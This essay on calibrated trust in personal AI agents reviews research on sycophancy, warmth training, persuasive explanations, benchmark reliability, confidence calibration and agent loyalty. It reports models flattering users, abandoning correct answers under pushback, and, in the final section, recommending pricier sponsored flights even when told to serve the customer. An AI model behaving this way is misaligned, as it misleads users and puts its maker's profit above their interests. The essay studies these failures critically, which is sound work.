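However, the default model was already agreeable. On one set of two-choice test questions, it sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time. Disagreement seems to reduce trust in a model, while extra flattery adds little if the model already flatters. If so, making a model less sycophantic would probably lower its trust ratings, even though the product has improved.

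Naveed and Fain also tested the four versions with a simulated user who kept pushing a wrong answer. The objective version still gave the right answer at the end in 81.9% of cases, the default in 59.6% and the most sycophantic in only 8.7%. Participants' trust did not reflect the gap between the default and most sycophantic versions. They had little chance to notice it, because they were discussing opinions and the model's errors appeared in a separate test of facts. Miscalibrated trust can persist in ordinary use in the same way, because people rate the conversation they had, which may contain no evidence about the quality that matters.

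It is also unclear whether participants disliked the objective version for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, since the instructions changed both. The less popular version did not always help people more, either. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

Lower trust does not protect people from flattery either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the response and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement affected their judgment of the dispute just as much.

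### Warmth and human-like manner

A warm manner could raise trust by suggesting benevolence. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as how far its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. They took real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' responses to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

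Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when it included a mistaken belief about the answer, which are situations where a user might most want an honest answer.

To check whether the training process itself caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. A developer who looked only at those tests could easily miss the damage.

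Some ways of adding warmth do not have this effect. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports experiments that changed a model's tone through instructions. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every response reduced its score on general knowledge questions from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same instruction raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the instruction's detail helped the model reason, but halved its score on medical questions. When the instruction asked for empathy only where appropriate, GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score stayed within about one point of its original level, and its general knowledge score was its highest. The effect of warmth on accuracy therefore depends on the model, the task and the method. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Even with the best instructions, its measured rate was 89.0% for GPT-4o-mini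 and 77.2% for Llama.

These experiments measured how warmth affects models, not users' trust, and the evidence that it raises trust is weaker than one might expect. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half the responses had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. Trust depended on whether the response took the participant's side, and the style made little difference.

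*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* looks separately at trust in an AI assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence. In this experiment, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion with a panel from an AI assistant beside it. They randomly varied whether the panel displayed one function or three, and whether it gave a reason for its output. Neither change reliably raised any of the three kinds of trust. But people who saw the assistant as more like a person also rated its benevolence higher, even after the analysis allowed for how intelligent they thought it was (a standardised coefficient of 0.34). Seeing it as more like a person had no reliable link with ratings of its integrity (0.07) or ability (0.02).

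Mao and colleagues did not vary how human-like the assistant was, so people may instead start to see an assistant as a person because they think it means well. Still, everyone in a given condition saw the same panel, with text the researchers had prepared in advance, so differences in how much goodwill those people saw in the assistant must have come from the people themselves.

If the link is causal, giving a personal agent a friendly name and a personality would make a user more confident that it puts her interests first, without changing her opinion of its skill. She might then check its arithmetic as carefully as before but stop comparing the internet contracts it recommends with others.

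### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An explanation should help a user tell good output from bad, but it can make this harder if a model explains its mistakes as fluently as its correct answers. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) had 205 people each judge 40 answers on subjects ranging from medicine to law. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, and a language model wrote a persuasive explanation for every one. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale and said what they based it on.

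People relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, the gap was much larger, with averages of 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

The near-tie understates how well people can spot errors, because it leaves out anyone who recognised an error from their own knowledge instead of relying on the explanation. Across all cases, wrong answers received about 0.4 points less trust than right ones. People distinguished between them mostly on easy questions, where trust averaged 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong ones. On hard questions, wrong answers received slightly more trust than right ones. Participants also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, but much less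 in mathematics, law and history.

Users are most likely to give a personal agent the tasks they find hard to check, such as reading the terms of an insurance policy. Unfortunately, these are also the tasks on which a good explanation tells them least.

The most convincing explanations in this experiment were neutral in tone and supported by citations or statistics. Flattering and empathetic explanations generally did worse. These findings seem to conflict with the results on sycophancy, perhaps because the participants were judging exam questions, in which they had no personal stake. Someone who asks whether she treated her sister badly cares about the answer, and may respond differently to being told she is right.

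Conversation makes a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with a language model that argued for a particular answer. In versions where participants never learned the correct answers, a model that had always argued for the wrong one still persuaded them 48% of the time. Discussion persuaded people far more often than the model's answer alone. Flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with persuasion, though this doesn't show that it caused people to be persuaded.

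### Retention and permissions

Besides approval ratings, a maker can pursue measures such as the usage patterns OpenAI tracks in its A/B tests. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic AI with similar questions. If that intention carries over into behaviour, a maker who keeps whichever version people use more will tend to keep the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to curb it.

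This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, which consists of stated intentions after a single interaction. A user who follows flattering advice into a dispute and loses might leave, so flattery could raise retention over a week but lower it over a year. OpenAI also withdrew its popular update within days. But long-term retention only corrects the problem if users blame the agent for their losses, and someone who falls out with her sister after a flattering conversation may well blame her sister.

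The maker of a personal agent could also set a target for permissions, such as how many accounts the average user connects. An agent does need some permissions, since it cannot pay bills without access to money. But the target gives equal weight to a permission granted after months of good work by the agent and one granted by clicking through a setup screen, perhaps out of a growing habit of approving whatever appears.

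Giving an agent more permissions also raises the reliability it needs, because its failures can do more harm. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, and the user gains 10 from a success and loses 40 from a failure. The delegation threshold is 40/50 = 0.8, so she gains 5 per task on average by delegating. Now she connects her savings account, and the loss from a failure rises to 190. The threshold becomes 190/200 = 0.95, and she loses 10 per task on average. She is now relying on the agent too much, even though it is as good as before and her estimate of it may be exactly right.

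An agent's maker can profit from excess trust just by charging a subscription or a fee per task. Commissions on the agent's recommendations would add a further conflict of interest.

### What developers say they aim for

Developers' published aims mostly oppose these pressures. The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* names honesty and transparency among its principles. The April 2025 update therefore went against the company's rules. OpenAI acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong tests of whether models meet them. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

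That promise addresses the incentive as well as the fault, because OpenAI can now reject a version that users prefer in favor of one they like less. OpenAI still decides when to apply the rule, and it would bear the commercial cost.

Other aims are harder to reconcile with calibration. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its Claude models to maintain a "warm relationship" with users. These aims don't contradict the rules against flattery, since a good doctor is both warm and honest. But the experiments on warmth training suggest that if a developer pursues warmth without testing for honesty, the model may become less honest. "Engaging" is more ambiguous, since it could mean that an agent is worth returning to or only that it is hard to stop using.

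### When raising trust is right

People also trust good systems too little. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it does better than the alternative. Jones and colleagues trace the idea to 2015 work by Dietvorst and others, and also cite later research that found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in other circumstances.

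Aversion can make a user lose most of the value an agent offers. Suppose an agent handles routine bills correctly 95% of the time, and each bill it handles is worth 7.5 to the user on average, as in the earlier example. If she gives up on the agent after its first mistake, there is a 40% chance that she will do so within ten bills (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Out of 100 bills, she will delegate about 20 on average and miss a gain of roughly 600. The mistake was predictable, and an agent that led her to expect it could have saved her most of that loss.

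People may not begin with too little trust. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In a comparison with human advisers, participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65%. People deciding whether to give an agent their bank login may be more cautious.

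Raising a user's trust helps to calibrate it when she underrates the agent in the respect that the new evidence concerns. If she already overrates her agent's loyalty, more proof of its skill with invoices may lead her to give it tasks for which loyalty matters more. The case for raising trust seems better for the objective version in Naveed and Fain's study. It resisted pressure the most, yet participants trusted it less than the default version, so it might have earned trust closer to what it deserved by disagreeing more tactfully.

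Tact would also have raised trust in a worse model, so a maker has reason to prefer evidence that depends on how good the agent is. The maker could apply the test for warranted trust by trying each proposed change on both the agent and a deliberately weakened version. A friendlier greeting would probably raise users' trust in both versions, but a list of past payments, each matched against the supplier's records, would raise it much more for the version that had paid the bills correctly.

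## How can users learn what an agent is able to do?

A user whose agent has paid her bills for a month has some evidence that it can pay bills. She would also like to know whether it can read the electricity meter, renew her insurance and contest a parking fine. With a human assistant she could guess, because someone who does a hard job well can usually do easier ones. That guess is less reliable with an AI agent, because the tasks that are hard for it are often different from those that are hard for her.

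### Which tasks are hard for a model

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People who tried an earlier, larger set of these questions did best on those about images (84% correct) and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%). The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on images. Across 19 narrower categories, people's accuracy was negatively correlated with the models' accuracy (ρ = −0.64). People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest categories.

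These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. That selection may also have exaggerated the reversal, but the results still show that a task can be easy for a person and risky to delegate. A user who lets her agent read the meter from a photograph, because anyone could do that, and works out the bill herself might do better to swap the two tasks.

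Users may learn less than they expect from testing an agent on a similar task. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four versions, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the logic. When one of the 12 best models failed on any version, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although reviewers had found the logic of all four consistent. An agent's ability may therefore be limited to something much narrower than the domains Mayer and colleagues had in mind for people.

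### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' study answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would be right in all 16 attempts, four at each of the four versions. The five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

If a model gets c out of n attempts at a question right, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, are all right is

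C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right on five attempts out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four of its attempts are all right is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four versions gives the score for the group.

A model with an independent 97% chance of success on every attempt would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better because their failures cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. A user can learn to avoid a task that her agent always gets wrong, but one good result can mislead her about a task that it only sometimes gets right.

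The models answered these single questions without tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models through two sets of longer tasks. GAIA involves browsing the web and working with files, and τ-bench simulates customer service. Each agent attempted each task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on four attempts out of five scores 0.36.

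Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Many agents were also sensitive to wording, so asking an agent to "end my plan" may produce a different result than asking it to "cancel my subscription". The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, and consistency can improve quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%.

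### Published scores

A user could start by looking up how an agent's model scored on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, is one of the benchmarks closest to real paid work. Its score is the share of projects in which the AI's result is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

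A user who concluded from the July figure that agents fail at five out of six projects would have been badly out of date by November. The scores also don't show which model is better in general. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, but GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, 83% to 74%.

If a user would gain 10 from a finished design and lose only 5 by having to reject a bad one, the delegation threshold is 33%, and a success rate of 41.3% is above it. If she could not recognise a bad design and would lose 40 by using it, the threshold rises to 80%, far above the success rate. Even in the first case, the 41.3% may not apply to her project, which may be much easier or harder than the average one in the index.

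A user's work may also be messier than the tasks in a benchmark. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on work from Epoch AI, the research group where all three researchers work. None of the models met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

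Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24. The agents' measured accuracy was significantly higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set.

Published scores can help a user choose which agents to try and may correct a badly outdated opinion. But she needs evidence about a particular task to decide whether to hand it over.

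### The agent's stated confidence

The agent could give users some evidence of what it is able to do by estimating its chance of success. Its estimates are calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. This differs from calibrated trust, which is a property of the user's attitude rather than the agent's statements.

Calibrated statements can still be useless. Suppose three agents each attempt the same 100 tasks and succeed at 80. Each agent states its confidence before it starts a task, and the user delegates the task only if that confidence is at least 80%. As in the earlier examples, she gains 10 from a success and loses 40 from a failure.

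| Agent | Stated confidence | Successes | Calibration error | Discrimination | User's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 tasks | 80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 90% on 60 tasks, 65% on 40 | 54 and 26 | 0 | 0.69 | 300 |
| C | 99% on 60 tasks, 90% on 40 | 54 and 26 | 0.154 | 0.69 | 0 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, weighted by the number of tasks. For agent C it is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.154. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

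Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its statements don help the user choose which tasks to delegate. Agent B is also perfectly calibrated, but its statements separate the safer tasks from the riskier ones, so she delegates 60 tasks and gains 300. Agent C separates them just as well but exaggerates. If she believes its statements, she delegates everything and gains nothing. Once she has learned that the tasks it rates at 90% have about a 65% chance of success, she can do those 40 tasks herself and also gain 300. A user can correct for exaggeration if she has enough past results to compare with the agent's statements, but she can't use those statements to tell safer tasks from riskier ones if they don't distinguish between them.

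Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer service tasks. On GAIA, whose tasks are closer to what a personal agent does, it had not improved noticeably and had worsened in some of the newest models. A user of such an agent might find that its average confidence is about right, yet still be unable to tell which results to check.

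The agents in that study also rated their confidence only after finishing each task. Such a rating can help a user decide whether to check a draft, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

Agents can express doubt in words as well as numbers. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to label the answers, and labels from a second model showed less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order. They did not examine hedging in correct answers, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful warning. But a lack of hedging is not reassuring, because most of the wrong answers contained none. In a study of older models described by UC Irvine (2025), people generally overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, and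 phrases that expressed uncertainty helped them judge it better.

### The look of the output

Many people judge an answer by whether it looks right. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements by language models. About two thirds of those who used such models had noticed one. Of these, 58% named poor content as the main sign, such as answers that were inconsistent or defied common sense. But a survey can only cover the errors that people noticed, and errors in a polished answer are easier to miss.

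Wrong answers often closely resemble right ones. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Correct visible reasoning did not guarantee a correct answer either. Among 132 failures to carry out a simple text procedure, mostly by small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step in 42 cases but then gave a different final answer.

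On longer tasks, a polished, complete result can mislead a user. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with an AI agent. Five each were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task their employer had previously used in hiring.

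The data did not show who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct it from the same variables it then used to make predictions, which data scientists call label leakage. For example, if a program labels people with few meetings as likely to leave and then "predicts" who will leave from their number of meetings, its predictions will match its labels almost every time, even though it has learned nothing about who leaves.

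Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 had models with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. The reported accuracy of the flawed models was typically 90% or more, which a novice would probably take as a sign of success. An expert should have taken such a high figure as a reason to check how the agent had constructed the labels.

### What experts did differently

The 13 participants who let the agent carry out the analysis completed 68% of the required work on average, compared with 27% for the six who steered its method. But participants who stayed more involved understood the result much better (ρ = 0.73).

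Ma and colleagues also report that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Validity scores averaged 52% for the 13 who delegated the analysis and 62% for the six who steered it. The researchers did not test that difference, but in a similar comparison between participants with high and low understanding, the gap in validity was small enough to be due to chance.

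Ma and colleagues counted eight participants as experts, based on how the participants rated their own data science experience and skills. Most of the people who explored the data first and split the problem into smaller steps were experts. One plotted the data to check the agent's description of it, and another started with a simple model so that he could follow each addition. The four people who challenged the agent's choices when they reviewed its work were all experts. Novices more often pasted in the whole task and accepted the result.

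Experts averaged 51% on questions about what they had built, and novices averaged 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who had handed the work to several agents at once and ran out of time to review the result. Only two people showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage. Both were data scientists, but four other experts missed it. Expertise seems to help only if people use it while they work.

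Diligence without expertise did not help much either. Two novices read the agent's output closely and still scored only 38% for validity. A third asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements, and a fourth had agents criticise each other. Both finished the whole task, but neither found the leakage in their model. A designer who spent the session asking the agent thoughtful questions built almost nothing and could not recall the details afterwards.

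A user's confidence is also poor evidence of what an agent can do. People who were more willing to trust AI before the session were more confident in the output afterwards (ρ = 0.68), but graders did not find their work any better. Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they supervised an agent. Seven of the 12 said they usually kept more control than they did in the session, although the unfamiliar task may have changed how they worked.

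The study had only 20 participants, one task and a short time limit, so it can suggest explanations but not confirm them. With more time, the experts might have finished more and the novices might have learned more.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A user has to realise that she doesn't know an answer herself before she can check the agent's answer or ask someone else to. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice weakens that awareness. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

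The researchers deliberately used wrong advice from a model called Step 3.5 Flash. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that the model would make up its answers. In one experiment, participants could click to see one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier. People declined to answer 44% of the questions without access to this advice, but only 3% with access.

People who received advice also got fewer questions right. Across the three later experiments, people who could earn nothing for accuracy answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without advice and 9.2% with it, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

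Small payments for accuracy helped a little. Participants who gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one asked for advice less often and got more answers right. But in the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question, people with access to advice still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared unrequested.

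People would not lose this much accuracy with a typical assistant. Even on these questions, newer models such as GPT-5.5 were often right, except on the hardest one. It can be sensible to stop answering "I don't know" when advice is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people do so as readily in that case. They did show that people often failed to notice when they were outside the area where the AI could help. A personal agent could create the same problem when filling in an insurance form. If it enters a plausible date in a field the user would have left blank, she may never look up the right one.

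### When checking is worth the effort

A user's own checks are worth making if they catch enough mistakes. Suppose she reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. The check costs her c and catches a share d of the agent's mistakes. She then does the task herself, which counts as zero, and she never rejects good work. The expected value of delegating becomes

pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

In the earlier example of disputed bills (p = 0.7, G = 10, L = 40), she loses an average of 5 per bill without a check. If a check costs her 2 and catches 90% of the mistakes, she gains an average of 3.8 per bill. If she knows little about billing disputes and the same effort catches only 20%, she still loses an average of 4.6. She needs to catch more than about 58% of the mistakes to gain on average.

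Almost any user can check an agent's work on some tasks. She can see whether a train ticket has the right date or whether her supplier's account shows a bill as paid, and she can count the objects in a picture or read a meter. People typically needed about a minute for each image question in Humanity's First Exam, so a user could catch many of the failures that would surprise her most, if she thought to check. She can also give the agent the same task twice, in different words, and compare the results. If they differ, at least one is probably wrong, although two matching results may both be wrong.

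Users' own impressions are a less reliable check on logic and arithmetic, because models are often more accurate than people at both. A user who disagrees with an agent's calculation may well be wrong herself, and could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A calculator or a second independent calculation would be a better test.

Most users cannot recognise a mistake in a legal clause, a medical recommendation or a statistical model, even if they read every line. They need someone who knows the subject to compare the agent's claims with the evidence behind them. In a follow-up exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues asked their participants to find flaws in a finished analysis. It reported correlations close to zero, but the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean. None of the participants, including the data scientists, noticed this inconsistency.

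Users may also need expert help more than once. An accountant could check the tax return an agent prepared this year, but if next year's return is slightly different, the agent may fail on the part that changed.

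## Can an AI agent be benevolent, and how could a user tell?

An accountant who checks a tax return prepared by an AI agent can find the agent's mistakes. But he probably wouldn't notice if the agent had filed a correct return through a service that costs $40 more than its rival and pays the agent's maker a fee. Whether an agent puts its user first in such cases is a question of benevolence. Some philosophers think the question makes no sense for a machine, because a machine doesn't want anything.

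### The category-mistake objection

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group behind the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. He nevertheless called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", since in his view only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning, versions of which they find in work by Ryan and several others:

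1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or keeps moral obligations to her.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The first step depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. A driver relies on a seat belt by acting on the assumption that it will hold. In Annette Baier's influential account, trusting a person also means counting on his goodwill. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, add that someone who trusts must be ready to feel betrayed, and that the trusted party must have a commitment to her. They argue that an AI system cannot owe its user anything, so she should think of herself as relying on it rather than trusting it.

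On this view, the words "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" don't apply to AI agents at all. If an agent signs its user up for an expensive internet contract because the provider pays its maker a commission, she can say that it served her badly, but not that it was disloyal.

The second step concerns current systems. Zanotti and colleagues assume it and leave open whether future systems could have motives. The main replies mostly accept it too, but dispute what trust requires.

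### Trust without a mind

One reply is that people can trust a machine in a derived sense, by trusting the people who designed or tested it. This fits the internet contract example if the maker told the agent to favour providers that pay. The maker has motives and can break a promise, so the user can reasonably feel betrayed by the maker. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis mention a couple who sued Google after Google Maps led them into a dangerous neighbourhood and they were robbed. But derived trust doesn't cover every failure. An agent might favour a provider only because its training data contained a lot of that provider's marketing. Nobody would have meant the user harm, but she still shouldn't let the agent choose her contracts.

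Another reply treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, an idea associated with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Zanotti and colleagues compare it to an account by Ferrario and others, in which a doctor trusts a medical AI when she relies on it without seeking further information about what it can do. By that standard, the user trusts her agent once she stops comparing its contracts with others. This describes her state of mind accurately without requiring the agent to have any particular state of mind, but she can't use it to decide when it is safe to stop comparing.

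Functional accounts look for something in the machine that plays the same role as goodwill in a person. Starke and colleagues hold that trustworthiness requires intentions, but define intentions loosely enough that an AI system might have them. An agent could be said to intend to save its user money if it searched for another cheap contract when the first sold out, whether or not anyone paid a commission. Critics would answer that this only imitates goodwill. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that a trustworthy party does the right thing for the right reasons, and that AI systems cannot recognise moral reasons.

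The agent's reasons matter more when the user has to predict what it will do in a new situation. They would make no difference to her bills if it chose the best contract in every situation she will ever face. A friend who has turned down a bribe out of affection for her will probably turn down the next one, even if it takes a different form. An agent that ignores commissions on internet contracts may still be influenced by free upgrades from hotels, so she needs evidence from a wider range of cases than she would for a friend.

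Dorsch and Deroy think reliability is enough. They call a system reliable if it succeeds at its task and would also succeed in other relevant circumstances, and they recommend showing people a score for its reliability. They limit this claim to tools that support human decisions and were trained on data with known right answers, such as one that helps child welfare staff decide which reports to investigate. An agent that plans holidays has no comparable set of right answers.

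The user also has to ask what the agent is reliable at. It might complete every purchase without error and just as reliably choose the seller that pays its maker. If its task is to find her the best contract, a test of its reliability has to include cases where a worse contract pays a commission. An agent that passes this test is disposed to put the user first even when its maker would gain from something else, and this is a form of benevolence she can observe. The objection that no current agent feels goodwill may be right, but the user can still find out whether an agent has this disposition.

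### Trusting the agent and trusting its maker

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, combine derived trust with trust in the system itself. They say that users of an AI assistant trust two parties, the assistant and its developer, and that each must meet two conditions:

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do. | It acts in line with the user's values and interests. |
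| Developer | It can build a capable assistant. | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. |

Trust is justified in one sense if the trusted party meets these conditions, and in another if the user has good evidence that it does. Users can only go by the evidence, which may be misleading. For example, if a maker with an excellent reputation began selling preferential treatment yesterday, a user who hadn't heard about it would have good reason to trust the maker, but that trust would be misplaced.

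An assistant can be misaligned by accident or by design. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns from an online forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses, and then gives convincing but unsafe advice. In their other main example, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Better engineering could fix the medical assistant, but the booking assistant already works as its developer intended.

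Users have trouble detecting the second kind of failure because they know much less than developers about what an assistant optimises for. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence at three levels. In design, developers should test how people use and come to trust the assistant, and keep monitoring it after release. As organisations, they should publish commitments precise enough that others can show when a developer has broken them, and have teams independent of the product's builders test the assistant. Outside the organisation, regulators, auditors and others should check the developer's claims, since its commercial aims may still conflict with its users' interests. With better evidence, users need less trust, though some uncertainty always remains.

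Manzini and colleagues also warn against too much distrust. A user who wrongly suspects her agent of working for advertisers might refuse help that would have saved her money, and such suspicion may be most common in groups that earlier technologies harmed.

All six researchers worked at Google, which develops AI assistants, but their account gives users reasons to doubt developers as well as to trust them. Its main weakness here is that alignment covers both benevolence and integrity. An agent that never exceeds its spending limit but always buys from its maker's partners would be partly aligned, and the user would need to know which of the two it lacked.

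### A test for benevolence

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) compares a general assistant, which should help a user make an informed decision, with a shop's representative, which should help the shop make a legitimate sale. Both may recommend a product that suits the buyer, but their advice may differ when the product doesn't suit her or its terms are bad. Similarly, a user can learn about her agent's benevolence only from cases where her interests differ from someone else's.

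Suppose she asks for an internet contract and the agent finds two that differ only in price. One costs $30 a month and pays the agent's maker nothing. The other costs $34 and pays the maker $80. Over a year, the second would cost her $48 more. Let λ be the weight the agent gives to a dollar for its maker compared with a dollar for its user. It will choose the more expensive contract if

80λ > 48

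which means if λ is greater than 0.6. An agent that cares only about the user has a λ of 0 and picks the cheaper contract, but so does one with a λ of 0.5, which would give up 50 cents of her money to earn its maker a dollar.

A smaller price difference makes the test stricter. If the second contract costs $31 a month, she loses only $12 a year, and any agent with a λ above 0.15 will choose it. She is also less likely to notice a loss that small. If the contract that pays a commission is the cheaper one, even a perfectly loyal agent will choose it, so she can't learn from the choice whether the agent is loyal.

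If an agent chooses a more expensive contract, the user can't conclude that it isn't benevolent, because it may have missed the cheaper one. Researchers can rule out this explanation by showing a model both offers.

### What models do when a sponsor pays

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, did this with 23 language models acting as a travel company's booking assistant. The researchers showed each model a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour the sponsoring airlines, which the researchers picked at random.

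Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. All four now have successors, so these figures are weak evidence of which company's current model is most loyal. But the models complied to very different degrees with the same wishes from the travel company, so trust in an agent and trust in the company behind it need separate evidence.

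When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, most became more loyal, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). This might be defensible if richer travellers mind the extra cost less, but they get nothing for the extra money. An agent that learns from a user's email that she has a high income could therefore be less careful with her money.

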